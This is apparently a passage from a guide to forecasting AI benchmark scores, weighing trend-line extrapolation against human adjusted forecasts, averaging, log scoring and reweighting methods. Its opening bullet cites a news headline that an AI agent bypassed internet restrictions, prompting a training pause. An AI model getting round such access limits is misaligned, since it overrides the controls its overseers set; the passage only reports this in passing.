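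- Pauses. In September 2026, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, as Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. It also dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*. But Artificial Analysis (2026) had reported the release of GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon by 18 November, so the delay to new models looks short.

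The ceiling has the clearest effect. Refitting the line with a ceiling of 95% gives a forecast of 85%, a ceiling of 90% gives 82%, and a ceiling of 85% gives 79%. The forecaster assigns these ceilings probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%. To account for the pauses, the forecaster subtracts one month of progress, which lowers the forecast by about a percentage point.

Falling interest needs separate treatment because it affects whether anyone tests the models, even if they keep improving. The forecaster gives a 20% chance that few leading models will be run on the original test again. In that case, the record is equally likely to end up below 70% or between 70% and 80%. The forecaster makes no allowance for leaked questions, so the adjusted forecast might be too low.

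| Record in September 2027 | Trend | Adjusted forecast | Equal average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 70% | 7% | 18% | 12.5% |
| 70–80% | 16% | 39% | 27.5% |
| 80–85% | 16% | 27% | 21.5% |
| 85–90% | 25% | 14% | 19.5% |
| Above 90% | 36% | 2% | 19% |

The medians are about 87% for the trend, 79% for the adjusted forecast and 82% for the average. The last column averages the probabilities in each row, not the percentiles.

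The adjusted forecast started from the trend line, so averaging the two counts that line twice and undoes half of every adjustment. A client who wanted separate forecasts would have to ask the forecaster for a distribution before anyone fitted the curve.

The average also gives a 19% chance to scores above 90%, nearly all of it from a line with a ceiling of 100%. There is good evidence that some answers are wrong, so a ceiling of 100% shouldn't get half the weight. It would be better to lower the ceiling in both forecasts before averaging them, so that they differ only on things that are uncertain, such as the effect of the pauses and how many models will be tested.

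### Keeping the forecast current

A client who wants to learn from the result has to save more than the final number. The file should contain:

- the exact question and the date of each forecast
- every score used, with its date, source, test version and set-up
- the curve's formula, ceiling and fitting period
- each person's forecast before and after seeing the curve
- each adjustment, with its cause, probability and effect
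- the combined distribution and the weights.

Sarma and colleagues warn that yearly assessments will be too slow if AI abilities start to change quickly. For a one-year benchmark forecast, updating every three months is reasonable. Some events justify an immediate update, such as a new test version, an audit, a rule change, or the score publisher's decision to stop testing. A new record does too, once the forecaster has checked that it is eligible.

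The organiser can work out in advance what the forecasts imply for each update. On Humanity's Last Exam, the trend line with a 100% ceiling gives 70% in December 2026 and 77% in March 2027, while the line with a 90% ceiling gives 74% in March. A record of 75% that month would be a reason to update the starting score, but it would hardly help in choosing between the two ceilings.

Sarma and colleagues also recommend checking several imperfect signals against each other, which here could mean comparing the original exam with HLE-Diamond. They suggest asking how a forecast would change under different decisions. For example, a government considering a limit on training could ask for one distribution with the limit and another without it, because an average of the two wouldn't help it decide.

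### Scoring both methods and changing the weights

After the deadline, the organiser should score the trend, the human forecast, the combination and a forecast of no change, all made on the same date. The organiser should also score the forecasts people made before and after seeing the curve. If the later ones are consistently worse, showing people the curve makes their forecasts less accurate. For adjusted trends, comparing the scores with and without each adjustment shows which kinds of cause were worth adjusting for.

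Under the logarithmic score, where lower is better, an equal average of the two forecasts can do worse than the better method by at most ln 2, or 0.69, on any one question, because it always gives the outcome at least half the probability that the better method gave it. If the record on Humanity's Last Exam ends up above 90%, the trend scores 1.02, the adjusted forecast 3.91 and the average 1.66. If it ends up between 70% and 80%, the scores are 1.83, 0.94 and 1.29, in the same order.

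A simple rule for changing the weights is to multiply each method's weight by the probability it gave to the outcome:

new trend weight = w·p₁ / (w·p₁ + (1 − w)·p₂)

Here w is the trend's current weight, and p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the trend forecast and the human forecasters assigned to what happened. Starting from equal weights, a record between 80% and 85% would lower the trend's weight to 37%. A record above 90% would raise it to 95%.

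That is a large change for one result. The formula assumes that one of the two methods is right about every question and that each result is independent evidence. In practice, a method can do well on one benchmark and badly on the next, and one new model can decide several questions at once. Keeping equal weights until results have come in from about ten separate developments, and then moving the weights only part of the way towards the formula's answer, is safer. With fewer results, Clemen's finding about simple averages is a better guide than the client's own record.

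The organiser should also find out why a forecast succeeded before giving its method more weight. If the record ends at 68% because nobody tested new models on the old exam, the forecaster deserves credit for considering that possibility, but the result is weak evidence about whether people or curves better predict how fast AI improves. A record that levelled off at 84% while scores on newer tests kept rising would support the lower ceiling, and the client should look for an audit before fitting the next curve. A large jump from a new training method is better evidence about the two forecasting methods, especially if the human forecasts gave it a real chance and the trend forecast did not.

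The trend forecast needs separate weights for benchmarks with many past scores and benchmarks with few. Ten good trend forecasts of METR's time horizon would justify giving the trend more weight in the next forecast of that series, but not in a forecast for a new benchmark with two scores.
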